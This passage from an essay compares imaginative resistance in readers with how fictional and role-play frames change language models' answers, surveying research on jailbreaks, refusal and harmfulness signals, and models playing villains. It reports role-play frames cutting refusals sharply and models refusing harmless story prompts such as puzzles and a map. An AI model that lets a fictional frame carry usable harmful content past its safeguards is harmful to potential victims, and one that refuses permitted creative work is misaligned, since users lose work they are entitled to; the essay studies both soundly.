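In Braddock and Dillard's analysis, narratives had small effects on people's attitudes and behaviour. The average person who encountered a narrative ended up with attitudes closer to its viewpoint than roughly 65% of those who did not. The estimated effect on behaviour is the largest but also the least certain, because it comes from only five studies. Braddock and Dillard found no evidence that it mattered whether the narrative was fictional.

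That last result is the most relevant here, but it has limits. Researchers in this field often use short narratives written to persuade, for example to encourage people to have a medical test, and they usually measure the effect soon afterwards. A thriller about a murderer may have no comparable effect on what its readers think of murder. These studies give some support to Gendler's worry about export, that a moral outlook accepted in a story may carry over into life, but they seldom tested anything as repellent as the Giselda sentence.

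Readers also pick up factual claims from stories, including false ones. In experiments published in 2006, Elizabeth Marsh and Lisa Fazio gave people short stories containing errors about the world and later tested their general knowledge. Many repeated the errors, and warning them beforehand that the stories might contain false information did little to prevent this.

Persuading someone with a story is not wrong in itself. *Uncle Tom's Cabin* helped turn people against slavery, and few would say that Harriet Beecher Stowe was wrong to use a novel to do it. These findings show that readers don't fully discount fiction, but it doesn't follow that authors should avoid influencing them.

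For usable content, it matters even less whether readers believe the author, because they can test the content themselves. A burglar who reads in a novel that a certain lock opens in a certain way can try it on a lock he owns.

### What a scene needs

A scene about a crime usually needs much less accuracy than the crime itself would. The audience only has to believe that a character knows how to make a drug or a bomb, but someone who wants to make one needs the right steps in the right order. Flying Cars and Food Pills observes that the technical material in "Deadline" was not strictly necessary to the plot, except to prove the agent's knowledge. An explanation with a mistake in it would still have convinced nearly every reader that the agent had that knowledge.

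Some authors and producers have made such mistakes on purpose. In an afterword to *The Sum of All Fears* (1991), a novel about terrorists who build a nuclear weapon, Tom Clancy wrote that he had changed some technical details, mostly for the sake of his conscience. He doubted that it would make any practical difference, since so much of the material was available elsewhere. The makers of *Breaking Bad* took advice from chemists but left out steps when they showed Walter White making methamphetamine. They did this so that nobody could use the series as a recipe, and critics still praised its realism.

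Frederick Forsyth's novel *The Day of the Jackal* (1971) describes a method of passport fraud that worked in real life. The assassin obtains a genuine British passport in the name of a child who has died. Criminals used the method for decades, and it became known in Britain as "Day of the Jackal fraud". Forsyth may not have been the source for most of them, and one could argue that he helped the authorities by drawing attention to the loophole. But the novel is exciting chiefly because the reader wonders whether the police will catch the assassin in time, and Forsyth could have included a small error in the passport method without losing that suspense.

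Changing details does weaken stories in some genres. Searle thinks genres differ partly in how committed their authors are to getting the facts right, so an error that would be harmless in a fairy tale is a flaw in a realistic novel. Readers of *Astounding* often looked forward to the long technical explanations more than anything else in a story. A deliberate mistake would have cheated them a little, but most could have enjoyed a correct account of fission that didn't explain how to build the bomb.

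Some object more generally that caution impoverishes art. The media companies that supported Paladin said that no music, video or book would be safe if the families were allowed to sue. Gregory also argued that ordinary speakers tend to avoid anything close to what the law forbids. In *Ashcroft*, the majority observed that the banned themes included teenage sexuality, which Shakespeare had written about in *Romeo and Juliet*. These are good reasons not to forbid subjects, but much weaker reasons to keep a poison's exact dose in a novel, because few readers would notice if it were wrong. The greater danger is that a nervous publisher who can't tell which detail matters will cut the whole poisoning.

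A scene is harder to separate from the method it depicts when the method is talking. Clancy could alter a measurement without spoiling a conversation, but the swindler Dennis's phone call to the old woman is itself the method. Lines that convince readers she would send her savings might well convince a real victim. Even so, a novelist rarely needs the whole call, and can tell it from the old woman's side or skip from the first lie to the bank counter. A real swindler needs an answer ready for every doubt his victim might raise, but including all those answers would make the scene very dull.

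## How a fictional frame changes a language model's answers

### Two comparisons

A novelist can leave most of Dennis's telephone call out of the book, and a chatbot that agrees to write the scene can do the same. The chatbot's answer might depend on how much of the call the user wants, or only on whether the request mentions a novel. Distinguishing these possibilities takes two comparisons, one that varies how much of the call the user asks for and one that varies whether the request mentions a novel.

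One comparison keeps the usable content the same and adds or removes the story. Researchers might ask a model for a working fraud script, then ask for the same script as a swindler's lines in a novel. If the model refuses the first request and grants the second, the story has changed its answer, even though the script is no less useful to a thief. A second comparison keeps the story and changes the usable content. For example, one version of a scene might include the whole scam call, and the other only the victim's side of it.

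Either comparison can mislead if researchers make it alone. A model that refuses everything to do with fraud passes the first, because the story makes no difference to its answers, and so does a model that will write anything. The second exposes both. But a model could pass the second by refusing the most blatant scenes, and still supply a good deal inside a story that it would refuse outside one. Here is how three imaginary models would answer:

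| The model responds to | Script on its own | Scene with the script | Scene without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usable content | Refuses | Refuses, or cuts the script | Writes |
| Any mention of fraud | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
| The fictional frame | Refuses | Writes | Writes |

Studies of jailbreaks usually make only the first comparison, and tests of over-refusal usually look at harmless requests by themselves.

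### Harmful answers under a frame

Lu and colleagues tested Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with harmful questions. When asked directly, the models gave harmful answers between 0.5% and 4.5% of the time. When the researchers first assigned the models a character likely to go along with the question, the rate rose to between 65.3% and 88.5%.

Some of those answers contained nothing usable. One character was an author who wants to subjugate women, and the harmful answer only gave his opinions on the laws he would like to see. People may well object to a chatbot that offers such opinions, but a novel about the man would need them. Because the rates count objectionable attitudes together with working advice, they show that a role changes the answers a great deal, but not how much usable content the answers contained.

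Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, came closer to making both comparisons. They took 920 harmful requests from two standard safety tests and wrote a harmless counterpart for each, with the same topic and answer format but no harmful goal. They gave both versions to four fairly small models, with and without a role-play scenario. The models refused between 41.0% and 99.4% of the harmful requests without a scenario, depending on the model and the test, and between 0% and 10.4% with one.

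Some of that drop may have occurred because three of the models received a standard opening instruction with the plain requests but not with the role-play requests. But the fourth model, Gemma, received no such instruction in either condition, and its refusals also fell sharply.

The scenarios were invented professional assignments with little or no plot. If such assignments work this well, fiction may have no special effect on these models.

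*DeflectBench* (2026), which tests whether models will write fallacious arguments, similarly found that refusal depended heavily on which of seven framings the request used and very little on the claim under dispute. Average refusal rates across 80 claims ranged only from 19.3% to 30.3%, whereas a coaching frame brought refusal close to zero in all four models. But the coaching frame also led the models to label between 89.2% and 99.1% of the resulting fallacies as fallacies. These labels are useful to a student, but a campaigner can delete them.

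The surrounding text can also make a model more careful. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 handled harmful requests better on the company's website, where a standing instruction includes safety guidance, than without that instruction.

### Harmless stories that models refuse

Koenitz, Barbara and Eladhari (2026), in *The GenAI4IDN Benchmark 3.0*, found the opposite error while testing AI tools on the design of interactive stories. Claude Fable 5 repeatedly refused four harmless prompts, for a plot, a set of rules and two puzzles, because the system had classified them as dangerous cybersecurity content. OpenAI's GPT Image 2 would not draw a map for an escape from a mental hospital. Claude Sonnet 5, which the researchers used as a judge, declined to give two of its ratings.

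When Koenitz and colleagues assessed creative tools, some refusals in their benchmark went away when they tried again, and others only after they stated that the content was fictitious. Calling a puzzle invented doesn't make it safer, so in those cases the label changed the answer without changing the substance of the request, as in a successful jailbreak. But the study did not set out to test labels, and since some prompts succeeded on a second try without one, some of the successes that followed the label may have been due to chance.

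In another case, there was a better reason for the frame to change the answer. A prompt asked about a player character's childhood fear of bananas, and the model declined to make things up, replying that it had no specific game in mind. The researchers solved this by telling it to act as a narrative designer inventing content. In Searle's terms, the model had taken a request for pretended assertions as a request for real ones, and the frame supplied the information it lacked.

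Four refusals among a few dozen text prompts is far more than one would expect from Anthropic's own tests. *Section 8*, an outside digest of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, reports an over-refusal rate of 0.06% for that model, against 0.41% for Sonnet 4.6 and 0.71% for Opus 4.6. It also reports that 97.84% of Mythos Preview's responses to rule-breaking requests were harmless. These overall rates are weak evidence about the effect of fiction, because they do not compare the same request with and without a story.

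The four refusals may not have come from Fable 5. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that small, separate classifiers check requests for risky biology tasks, and that the system sends flagged requests to a less capable model. One of the company's cybersecurity classifiers probably stopped the puzzles. If so, the refusals are hardly any evidence of how Fable 5 itself would have responded to the prompts.

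According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, the outside evaluators of one long test also reported refusals, with Fable 5 flagging science questions as "cybersecurity or biology" and refusing about 35% of the tasks.

On one set of cybersecurity tests, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more harmless ones, which is the usual trade-off between the two errors. A developer who reports only the increase in refusals of malicious requests has not shown that the model got better at distinguishing them from harmless ones.

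### Why a story might change the answer

One possible explanation is uneven training. Developers teach refusal largely through examples, which cannot cover every way of asking for something. A model may therefore learn to refuse requests that resemble the examples but answer others that would help a criminal just as much.

*Why Do LLMs Help with Scientific Misconduct Requests* (2026) gives some support to this, though it did not involve fiction. Eight models refused 52% of requests for help with scientific misconduct. When the researchers turned the same requests into questions about whether the act was acceptable, refusal rose to 88%. The models recognised the reworded requests as misconduct more than 94% of the time. They were also less likely to refuse when the request looked like ordinary editing, such as shortening a methods description while leaving out the use of synthetic images.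 The rise to 88% may overstate the effect, because an answer that the act is unacceptable presumably counts as a refusal, and disapproving of an act is easier than turning a user down. A cleaner test stated plainly what the user wanted to conceal, which raised refusal from 49% to 65%.

A second possibility is that models feel the pull of the story. (The pull is statistical: in most of the thrillers a model has learned from, a hacker who starts to explain a plan goes on to explain it.) Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SafeSpec*, call this "contextual inertia" and describe models as putting narrative coherence before safety. They think a jailbreak makes safe continuations improbable but rarely eliminates them. Their defence checks the text piece by piece. When a piece looks unsafe, the system goes back a step, inserts a reminder to check for harm, and samples several new continuations.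 If each has an independent probability *p* of being safe, the chance that at least one of *K* samples is safe is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*

If *p* is 0.1, eight samples give a 57% chance of at least one success. Going back and adding the reminder are both meant to raise *p*, so that fewer samples are needed.

The defence, which reminds the model to look for harm, reduced the success rate of jailbreaks on Qwen3-32B by 15%. This fits the idea of inertia, because the reminder interrupts the story, but it might help even if inertia isn't the cause. The defence also instructs the model to end with a refusal if the text is harmful, whereas a novelist would much rather have the story skip to a later scene.

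A third possible explanation is that a fictional frame moves the model away from the Assistant persona. Lu and colleagues had models answer an innocuous question in character and then asked a harmful question. The further the model's activity had moved from the Assistant in the first answer, the more often it gave a harmful second answer (r = 0.39 to 0.52). This distance leaves most of the variation unexplained, and part of the unexplained variation depends on the character. An angel and a demon are about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gives more harmful answers.

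Fiction does not always cause this drift. In simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, models helping with writing stayed within the Assistant's usual range, as they did when helping with code. They drifted much further in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI. However, requests for a specific authorial voice were among the messages that moved models away from the Assistant. A chatbot can probably edit a crime novel without drifting, but it may drift when it has to write in a particular voice, such as Dennis's.

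Lu and colleagues also tried to prevent the drift by keeping the activity from falling below a typical Assistant level. This cut harmful answers from models playing assigned characters by nearly 60% without lowering the models' scores for following instructions, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. The remaining rate would still be many times higher than the rate for direct questions, so drift cannot be the whole explanation. None of the four tests involved writing fiction, and the restriction might well make a character like Dennis less interesting.

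These mechanisms are compatible. A single request could fall outside the training examples, begin a story that calls for a harmful continuation, and move the model away from the Assistant.

### Harmfulness and refusal as separate signals

A model that answers a request under a fictional frame might represent the request as less harmful than it would without the frame, or it might represent it as equally harmful but fail to refuse. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) developed a way to distinguish these two cases.

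Earlier researchers had found a "refusal direction", a pattern in a model's internal activity that makes it refuse. Strengthening the pattern produces refusals of harmless requests, and removing it stops refusals of harmful ones. Many people assumed that the same pattern represented harmfulness. Zhao and colleagues became suspicious because of the markers that come between the user's message and the model's reply. When they deleted these markers, models refused harmful requests much less often, although the requests themselves had not changed. So they examined the activity at two points, the end of the user's instruction and the end of the markers:

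1. They sorted instructions into four groups: harmful ones that the model refused, harmless ones that it accepted, harmful ones that it accepted, and harmless ones that it refused.
2. They used the first two groups, where the model had behaved correctly, to find two clusters of activity at each point.
3. They checked which cluster the model's mistakes fell into.

When the model accepted a harmful request, its internal activity was closer to its activity for other harmful requests at the end of the instruction, but closer to its activity for other accepted requests at the end of the markers that follow. The activity seems to reflect harmfulness at the first point and whether the model will refuse or accept at the second.

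The difference between the harmful and harmless clusters at the first point gives a "harmfulness direction". In Llama 2, Zhao and colleagues found that its similarity to the refusal direction was only about 0.1, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. But strengthening either direction makes a model refuse harmless requests, so we can't tell from refusals alone that the two have different functions.

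To separate recognising harm from refusing, the researchers used a task in which the two would lead to different answers. They told the model what a user wanted and asked whether the request could cause harm, allowing only "Certainly" or "No" as an answer. When the user wanted to make a cake, the model answered "No". Strengthening the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", meaning that the request could cause harm, while strengthening the refusal direction left it at "No".

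A reader of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* on the forum LessWrong objected that "No" in the cake example is an answer, not a refusal. The authors replied that the refusal direction may work quite shallowly, by producing words that models typically use to refuse. The paper's bomb example supports this, because strengthening the refusal direction also made the model say "No" there, in effect denying that a bomb could cause harm. A preference for the word "No" would also explain the cake result, which is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that the refusal direction leaves the model's assessment unchanged. The objection does not apply to the harmfulness direction, which changed the answer to "Certainly".

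Zhao and colleagues found that the refusal signal was weak overall in jailbreaks. For some jailbreaks, though, the harmfulness signal remained strong, so the model contained information that could have supported a refusal but went unused. They also built a detector that reads the harmfulness signal directly. On requests that used persuasion to get past the model Qwen2, they report that the detector was right 75% of the time, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate safety model.

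Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, found that different kinds of jailbreak weaken different signals in the model. Giving the model a persona weakened the refusal signal but not the harmfulness signal, rewriting the request did the reverse, and disguising it as code weakened both. In the first two cases, the harmfulness signal was strong again once the model had begun to write its answer, which Chua and colleagues think is too late to change the response. This evidence suggests that a role changes the model's response more than its assessment of the request, while a sufficiently clever rewording can change the assessment too. Oddly, the rewritten requests succeeded even though the refusal signal was strong, so that signal evidently does not determine the response alone.

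The harmfulness signal may partly reflect style and subject, because Chua and colleagues derived it by comparing 300 requests from a safety test with 300 ordinary chat prompts, which differ in those ways as well as in harm. Chowdhury and colleagues reduced this problem by using matched requests, and they found a similar result. Where role-play had overcome a refusal, the contrast between harmful and harmless requests kept 75% to 80% of its usual strength at the request, but only 9% to 14% just before the answer. Where the model still refused, the contrast kept 26% to 30% at that later point. Some persistence at the request is expected, because the harmful and harmless versions use different words there. These models also process text from left to right, so nothing after the request can affect the activity recorded at it.

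Chowdhury and colleagues then altered the models' activity just before the answer, which restored refusals, in some settings for every harmful request. But when they reversed the effect of the scenario, refusals of the harmless counterparts also rose, by 33.5 percentage points in Llama and 87.4 in Gemma. The change made the models more inclined to refuse without making them better at choosing what to refuse.

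Chua and colleagues had more success by training models so that the harmfulness and refusal signals rise together. Jailbreaks succeeded less than a quarter as often, and over-refusal fell below the level of the original models. This approach is less certain to suit fiction, because a model that refused whenever it recognised harm could not write crime novels. Any competent reader would recognise the harm in a scene where Dennis lies to an old woman, for example, whether or not his lines would work on a real victim.

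For the same reason, a strong harmfulness signal in a model that complies does not prove that something has gone wrong. A novelist writing Dennis's call also recognises fraud and has no reason to stop. Zhao and colleagues speak of the model's "belief" that a request is harmful, but they measured a pattern that differs between harmful and harmless requests. The pattern does not show whether a reader could copy a fraud out of the story and use it.

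### When rewording changes the judgment itself

In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) found that models' moral judgments often change with wording, which one might not expect if a model's assessment of harm is fairly stable. They took 2,939 personal conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, reworded them, and asked four models who was at fault. Small edits changed 7.5% of the verdicts, about the same share that changed when the models were asked again without edits. Retelling the conflict from a different point of view changed 24.3%.

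Two reviewers checked 100 of the reworded conflicts and agreed that the rewording had left the central conflict unchanged in every one. But the retellings also removed the forum's own vocabulary, and the instructions to the model changed to match, so point of view may not explain all of the change in the model's answers.

The form of the question mattered even more. In a smaller sample, models blamed the narrator alone in 38.2% of cases when instructed to give a verdict first. When given just the story, they did so in 9.2% of cases and often offered sympathy and practical advice. Similarly, in the study of scientific misconduct, models were stricter when judging an act than when helping with it. Someone who requests a fictional scene isn't asking for a judgment either.

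In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) put a short, irrelevant anecdote, for example about a pleasant picnic or a foul smell, before an unchanged moral problem. In one small Llama model, unpleasant anecdotes lowered the average probability of the right choice by over 30% even in clear cases, such as whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run. Pleasant and neutral anecdotes also lowered it, so much of the effect came from having any anecdote at all. The larger GPT-4.1 was mostly unaffected when it judged other people's behaviour.

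These results are easier to reconcile with Zhao and colleagues' than they first appear. In van Nuenen and Sachdeva's study, verdicts that nobody was at fault changed 54.0% of the time, compared with 8.9% for verdicts that only the other person was at fault. Wording had the most influence when the case was unclear. The requests in safety tests are mostly blatant, and a model can still register them as harmful whatever role it has taken on. It is much less clear how much of a swindler's phone call a novel can include, so the wording of such a request may well affect the model's assessment of harm as well as its answer.

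## Language models and imaginative resistance compared

A model may agree to write a story but not make the requested claim true in it. If asked for a story in which Giselda was right to kill her baby because it was a girl, the model might write one in which the villagers praise her but the narrator clearly doesn't. This would resemble imaginative resistance more than a refusal would, because readers also tend to treat such a verdict as somebody's opinion and keep their own.

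The failure would count as something like imaginative resistance only if the same model had no trouble with equally strange claims that aren't about value, such as that a baby can fly. A model that has trouble with both may simply be bad at stories.

Human authors also fail to make some moral claims true in their stories. Walton easily wrote the Giselda sentence, yet most readers deny that it is true in the story. A model that writes "Giselda did the right thing" in a narrator's voice has therefore done no more than Walton did. Researchers would learn more by giving the model a finished story and asking what is true in it, as Liao and his co-authors asked people about Mary and Ixchel. Researchers could also give it Black and Barnes's writing task and see whether it changes Giselda's reason for the killing. Experiments so far have tested only parts of this.

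### Stories in which a falsehood is true

In an early study of models as authors, *Assessing Language Models' Worldview for Fiction Generation*, Khatun and Brown (2024) gave four models 20 statements, ten conspiracy theories and ten fictional claims, and asked them to write, for each, a 500-word story in which it was true. Mistral-7B-OpenOrca mostly wrote stories that presented the statement as false but had one character who believed it. Sometimes the character turned out to be right, and sometimes the statement remained a personal belief. ChatGPT often mentioned the statement but did little with it. GPT-4 Turbo and a small model called Zephyr usually made the statement true, but their plots were all alike. For example, nobody believes in unicorns until someone goes deep into the jungle and finds one, and no story begins in a world where unicorns are ordinary.

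Mistral's stories resemble the reader's reply, "That's what you think." But readers easily accept unicorns, and none of the 20 statements was a moral verdict. Khatun and Brown mention that ChatGPT was evasive about some of the harsher stereotypes in their larger collection, and this evasiveness is closer to ordinary refusal.

Khatun and Brown think the models lacked a stable picture of the real world that they could then alter. They questioned nine models about 885 statements, and GPT-3 agreed both with a user who thought affirmative action was necessary and with one who thought the opposite. But the wording of the story request may explain the plots just as well. A writer asked for a story "where the following statement is true" could easily write a plot about discovering that it is true, and no human writers did the task for comparison. The models also date from 2023 or earlier and were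 far weaker than current ones.

### Playing the villain

Later studies have mostly asked models to play characters. Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Too Good to be Bad*, assembled 800 characters from published fiction, 200 at each of four moral levels, from paragons such as Jean Valjean to villains such as Joffrey Baratheon. Each model received a description of the character and a scene, and an instruction to perform as an expert actor. A judging model then listed every lapse from the character and graded its severity from 1 to 5. If *D* is the sum of these deductions, *D*ₘ the largest of them and *T* the number of times the character speaks, the score is

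*S* = 5 − 0.5*D* − 0.1*D*ₘ + 0.15*T*

The last term compensates characters who speak more and so have more chances to go wrong.

| Moral level | Average score |
|---|---|
| Moral paragons | 3.21 |
| Flawed but good | 3.14 |
| Egoists | 2.71 |
| Villains | 2.62 |

Most of the drop is between flawed but good characters and egoists, so the models seem to have more trouble with selfishness than with the further step to malice. They also tended to make subtle villains crude. In one fantasy scene, a manipulative queen tries to talk her way into a suspicious king's tower. GLM-4.6, the model that played villains best, wrote a wary exchange of hints and provocations. Claude Opus 4.1 had the pair trade insults and threats. Yi and colleagues suggest that safety training discourages deceitful language more than it discourages plain aggression.

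The scores for individual traits support this explanation less well than the researchers suggest. Hypocritical and deceitful villains lost the most points, but paragons described as loyal lost about as many (3.43) as characters with negative traits did on average (3.41), and it is hard to see why safety training would interfere with loyalty. Schemers may also be hard to write for reasons unrelated to morality, since they have to want one thing and say another for a whole scene.

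*Identifying and Mitigating Bottlenecks in Role-Playing Agents* (Jun, Choi and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that training is responsible. It compares two versions of one model, OLMo 3.1, from before and after a stage of training that favours answers people prefer. Before this stage, there was no statistically significant difference in fidelity to the characters between scenes with mostly immoral characters and scenes with mostly moral ones. After it, the fidelity score fell from 13.44 to 7.01 in the mostly immoral scenes and rose slightly, from 15.88 to 16.67, in the mostly moral ones.

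The earlier version could play immoral characters about as faithfully as moral ones, but the later version mostly didn't. Other fully trained models apparently kept the ability. Jun and colleagues more than doubled the fidelity score for immoral scenes in the small model Qwen3-8B by changing only how it selected words, without retraining it.

The debate between cantians and wontians lacks this kind of evidence because nobody can compare a reader with the same reader before her moral education, and people's reports of what they could have imagined are unreliable. With a model, researchers can keep the versions from before and after preference training and test both. For OLMo, at least, the result favours something like unwillingness, if the word can mean that training has made a behaviour unlikely without removing the ability. But scenes with immoral characters already scored lower overall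 before preference training. Jun and colleagues allow that the conflict and manipulation in such scenes may simply be harder to write.

Training could also affect what a character decides to do. In *RoleCDE*, Lai, Song and colleagues (2026) gave 17 models dilemmas in which a role's values conflict with ordinary ethics. Twelve of the models chose the ethical option more often than the role's. The share of cases in which a model followed the role ranged from 13% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 59% for GPT-4.1. But the roles were often ordinary. One was a trade compliance officer who must decide whether to report a minor problem that could delay an urgent shipment, and a model that reports it may be playing the role accurately.

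In *ANIMASK*, the newest of these studies, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave the characters more freedom to act. They stopped 40 stories partway through and let six recent models play the characters from there. At each important choice, they also asked what the same model would do without the character's personality and goals. A judging model rated every action on a five-step scale: yield, hold, press, oppose and cross. "Cross" means crossing a line by force, threat, coercion, theft or deception.

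These models usually had characters cross a line, doing so 80% of the time when the character's description called for it and at 66% of those same points without the description. Zhang and colleagues emphasise the 20% of cases in which the character did something milder than the description called for, compared with only 3% when it called for pressing. They conclude that the description determines who the character is, but the model limits how far the character will go.

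However, crossing a line is the top of the scale, so any departure from it has to be milder. At the other end, characters whose descriptions called for yielding did so only 67% of the time. The models seem to have moved characters towards the middle from both ends, which looks more like a general preference for moderate actions than a moral scruple. Their plots were also inconclusive when nothing wicked was involved. In one original script, a secretary accepts an offer that would save her cousin, but in all six models' versions the story ends without her accepting or refusing it.

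A model that writes a weak villain is closer to an actor who is reluctant to perform certain scenes than to a reader who shows imaginative resistance. Readers easily accept that Joffrey is cruel, and a model that makes him milder hasn't rejected any claim that his cruelty is right. In Zhang and colleagues' study, the character Isolde puts her own supremacy above any moral restraint. She affirmed this in every interview the researchers held with her during the story, but the model had her back down when the time came to act on it. This reverses the usual pattern of imaginative resistance. Readers of *Death on a Freeway*, for example, accept Craig's act but reject the verdict on it.

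### Possibility and truth inside the model

Researchers can also look for a difference in a model's internal activity. *Is This Just Fantasy?* (Lepori, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied how models represent four kinds of event. Chilling a drink with ice is probable, chilling it with snow is improbable, and chilling it with fire is impossible. Chilling it "using yesterday" is inconceivable, because the phrase makes no sense in any world. For each pair of categories, the researchers averaged the difference in activity between matched sentences to get a direction, much like the harmfulness direction. They then classified new sentences by how far each lay along it.

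In models with at least two billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), this method worked at least as well as using the probability the model gave each sentence, and often much better. It also reflected people's uncertainty. For example, about 53% of people thought someone could stay awake for five days, and the estimate from Gemma's activity was 67%. The direction separating impossible from inconceivable events was related to how easily people could imagine what a sentence described.

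Lepori and colleagues included no moral claims, but their method could be extended to them. Barnes and Black found that people have more difficulty imagining morally deviant worlds than unlikely ones, but less than contradictory ones. If models also placed the Giselda sentence between unlikely and contradictory ones, they would have learned from text some of what people find hard to imagine. This would still not solve the fictionality puzzle, since Kim, Kneer and Stuart found that people are less willing to accept value claims than factual claims as true in a story, even when the value claims are no stranger.

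In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied truth instead of possibility. They found a direction in the activity of Google's Gemma 3 that separated factual answers from false ones, then gave the model conversations and stories to see what changed. In one conversation, the model's part was to explain the spiritual power of chakras and eventually declare itself a god. Afterwards, the direction was reversed for questions about chakras, so that false answers were represented as factual. The model's accuracy on those questions fell from 77.8% to zero, while its accuracy on general science fell only from 99% to 95%.

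Stories had much less effect than the conversations. The signal hardly changed after a story about a civilisation living inside the sun, and changed somewhat more after one about a conscious language model also named Gemma. The result is tentative because there were only two stories, but it fits the distinction between writing lines for a character and answering as the character. Playing a part seems to carry over into the model's answers about the world more than telling a story does.

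This is evidence about export, because the researchers were tracking real facts. It doesn't show whether the model would accept that, in the story, there are people inside the sun. Researchers would have to ask the model whether the claim is true in the story and whether it is true in reality, then ask both questions about a moral verdict.

Lampinen and colleagues found a direction for ethics that reversed after a short exchange in which the user announced that it was "opposite day" and the model gave false answers accordingly. The researchers suspect that the direction partly reflects which answer the model treats as correct in the circumstances. The reversal therefore may not show that a model will accept any morality. A child playing the same game will also say that stealing is good without imagining a world where it is.

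Labels work less well during training than in conversation. *Believe It or Not* (2025) trained models on documents containing false facts, with a notice at the start that the contents were false. The models could recognise the notice when asked about it, but still came to treat the false facts as true to some extent. A model trained to pretend that the facts were true did not absorb them. Marsh and Fazio's readers also picked up errors from stories despite a warning, though reading a story once is very different from being trained on a large set of documents.

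### Whether models imagine

One might object that it makes no sense to ask what a language model can or can't imagine. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) argues that a chatbot has no beliefs or intentions in the literal sense, and can only play characters who have them. The paper describes this as "role-play all the way down", with no true voice underneath. It compares the chatbot to someone who plays twenty questions without choosing an object. The chatbot keeps each answer consistent with its earlier ones, but if it is asked to answer again after naming the object, it may name a different one.

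On this view, a model has no moral outlook of its own to protect, so it can't resist a verdict as a reader does. At most, it can play someone who resists. Milička (2024) concludes in *Theoretical and Methodological Framework for Studying Texts Produced by Large Language Models* that researchers who report that a model cannot do something have shown only that they failed to find a character, produced by that model, who can. The poorly played villains in *Too Good to be Bad* may therefore be the Assistant's failures as an actor, and a different prompt might produce a better actor.

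Shanahan and colleagues limited their argument to base models and said that further training might blur the distinction between the program and its characters. Later evidence suggests that it does. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the action a model chose when given no personality was already compatible with the character's description about three quarters of the time. Some tendencies, such as leaving a plot unresolved, appeared in story after story. A defender of the role-play view could attribute these tendencies to the Assistant and treat it as one more character. But if that character appears by default and influences all the others, it is much more permanent than they are.

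Machine-learning researchers sometimes avoid the issue by defining imagination through its results. *Is Imagination Derived from Hallucination?* (2026) defines it as the capacity to produce novel and appropriate content. In its test of 79 models, an invention counts as imagination if the prompt invited it and as hallucination if nothing supported it. By this standard, a model that writes about a virtuous infanticide has imagined one. A reader who silently pictures Lizzie Bennet at a ball has produced nothing, though philosophers would consider this a standard case of imagining. Meeting the paper's definition is therefore no evidence of imagining in the philosophers' sense.

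The objection to talk of imagining is therefore strong against the imaginative puzzle, which requires someone who is trying to imagine, but much weaker against the fictionality puzzle. On Walton's account, a chatbot's story can be a prop whatever happened inside the program, so its readers can ask what is true in it. If the story ends with the statement that Giselda did right, the readers will presumably balk as they do at Walton's version, and the resistance would be theirs rather than the program's.

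### What readers resist and what models can supply

Resistance comes mainly from a story's audience and refusal from its producer, so they tend to apply to different parts of the story. For example, they apply differently to Dennis's telephone call.

| Part of the story | Typical reader | Language model | Value to a real swindler |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim that Dennis was right to rob her | Rejects it | Hardly tested | None |
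| Dennis as a subtle liar | Accepts him | Often plays such characters badly | Some, if his lines are good |
| The full script of the call | Accepts it | May write it under a fictional frame | The whole method |

Readers are most guarded about a story's moral verdicts, which a swindler can't use, and they accept its practical facts easily. A reader of the imaginary hospital novel *Doctors* trusts its author about thyroid surgery but not about whether the surgeon was right to let a girl die. This is reasonable, since authors often know more than their readers about surgery and seldom know more about right and wrong. But it means imaginative resistance offers almost no protection against usable content. Anyone who reads a correct recipe for poison in a thriller can export it to real life without approving of the poisoner.

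Suppose developers gave a model imaginative resistance just like ours. If asked for a novel about Dennis, it would resist writing a narrator who calls the fraud right. But it might still supply every line of the call, as long as the narrator disapproved. A different model might write the narrator's praise and leave out the lines that would work in a real call. The second model would be better both for a novelist with an odious narrator and for the old woman.

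There is some evidence that a language model can play immoral characters more faithfully while still producing little unsafe text. When Jun and colleagues made Qwen3-8B portray such characters more faithfully, the share of the characters' speeches that a safety model flagged as unsafe rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. Most of what makes a character wicked is apparently not dangerous to anyone outside the story. However, the safety model judged each speech separately, and Jun and colleagues acknowledge that it could have missed persuasion that builds up over a long conversation.

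The main reason not to dismiss verdicts altogether is that stories shift people's attitudes a little, and a chatbot can tell a great many stories. A charming narrator who despises some group could do harm without supplying any instructions. Gendler's readers refuse to adopt the view of real girls that the Giselda sentence expresses, and their reason is a good one no matter who wrote the sentence.

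Deceit is also harder to divide into attitude and method than most vices. A king in a story can be as cruel as the plot requires without teaching anyone a method, but a manipulator's lines, like Dennis's, may work outside the story too. Shanahan and colleagues make a similar point about chatbots that can act in the world: someone tricked into sending real money would take little comfort from learning that the chatbot was only playing a role. Yi and colleagues found that deceitfulness and manipulation were among the hardest traits for models to portray, and these are therefore the traits where a better performance is most likely to be usable. The crude version of the scene outside the tower would disappoint a novelist, but its insults and threats wouldn't help anyone trying to talk an old woman out of her savings.

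## How developers' rules treat fiction

Developers who want a model to write Dennis as a convincing liar, but not to supply a working fraud script, have to decide how much detail the scene can include before it becomes usable for fraud. OpenAI and Anthropic both address fiction in the documents they publish about how they want their models to behave. OpenAI's is called the Model Spec, and Anthropic's is called a constitution, which it uses in training its Claude models.

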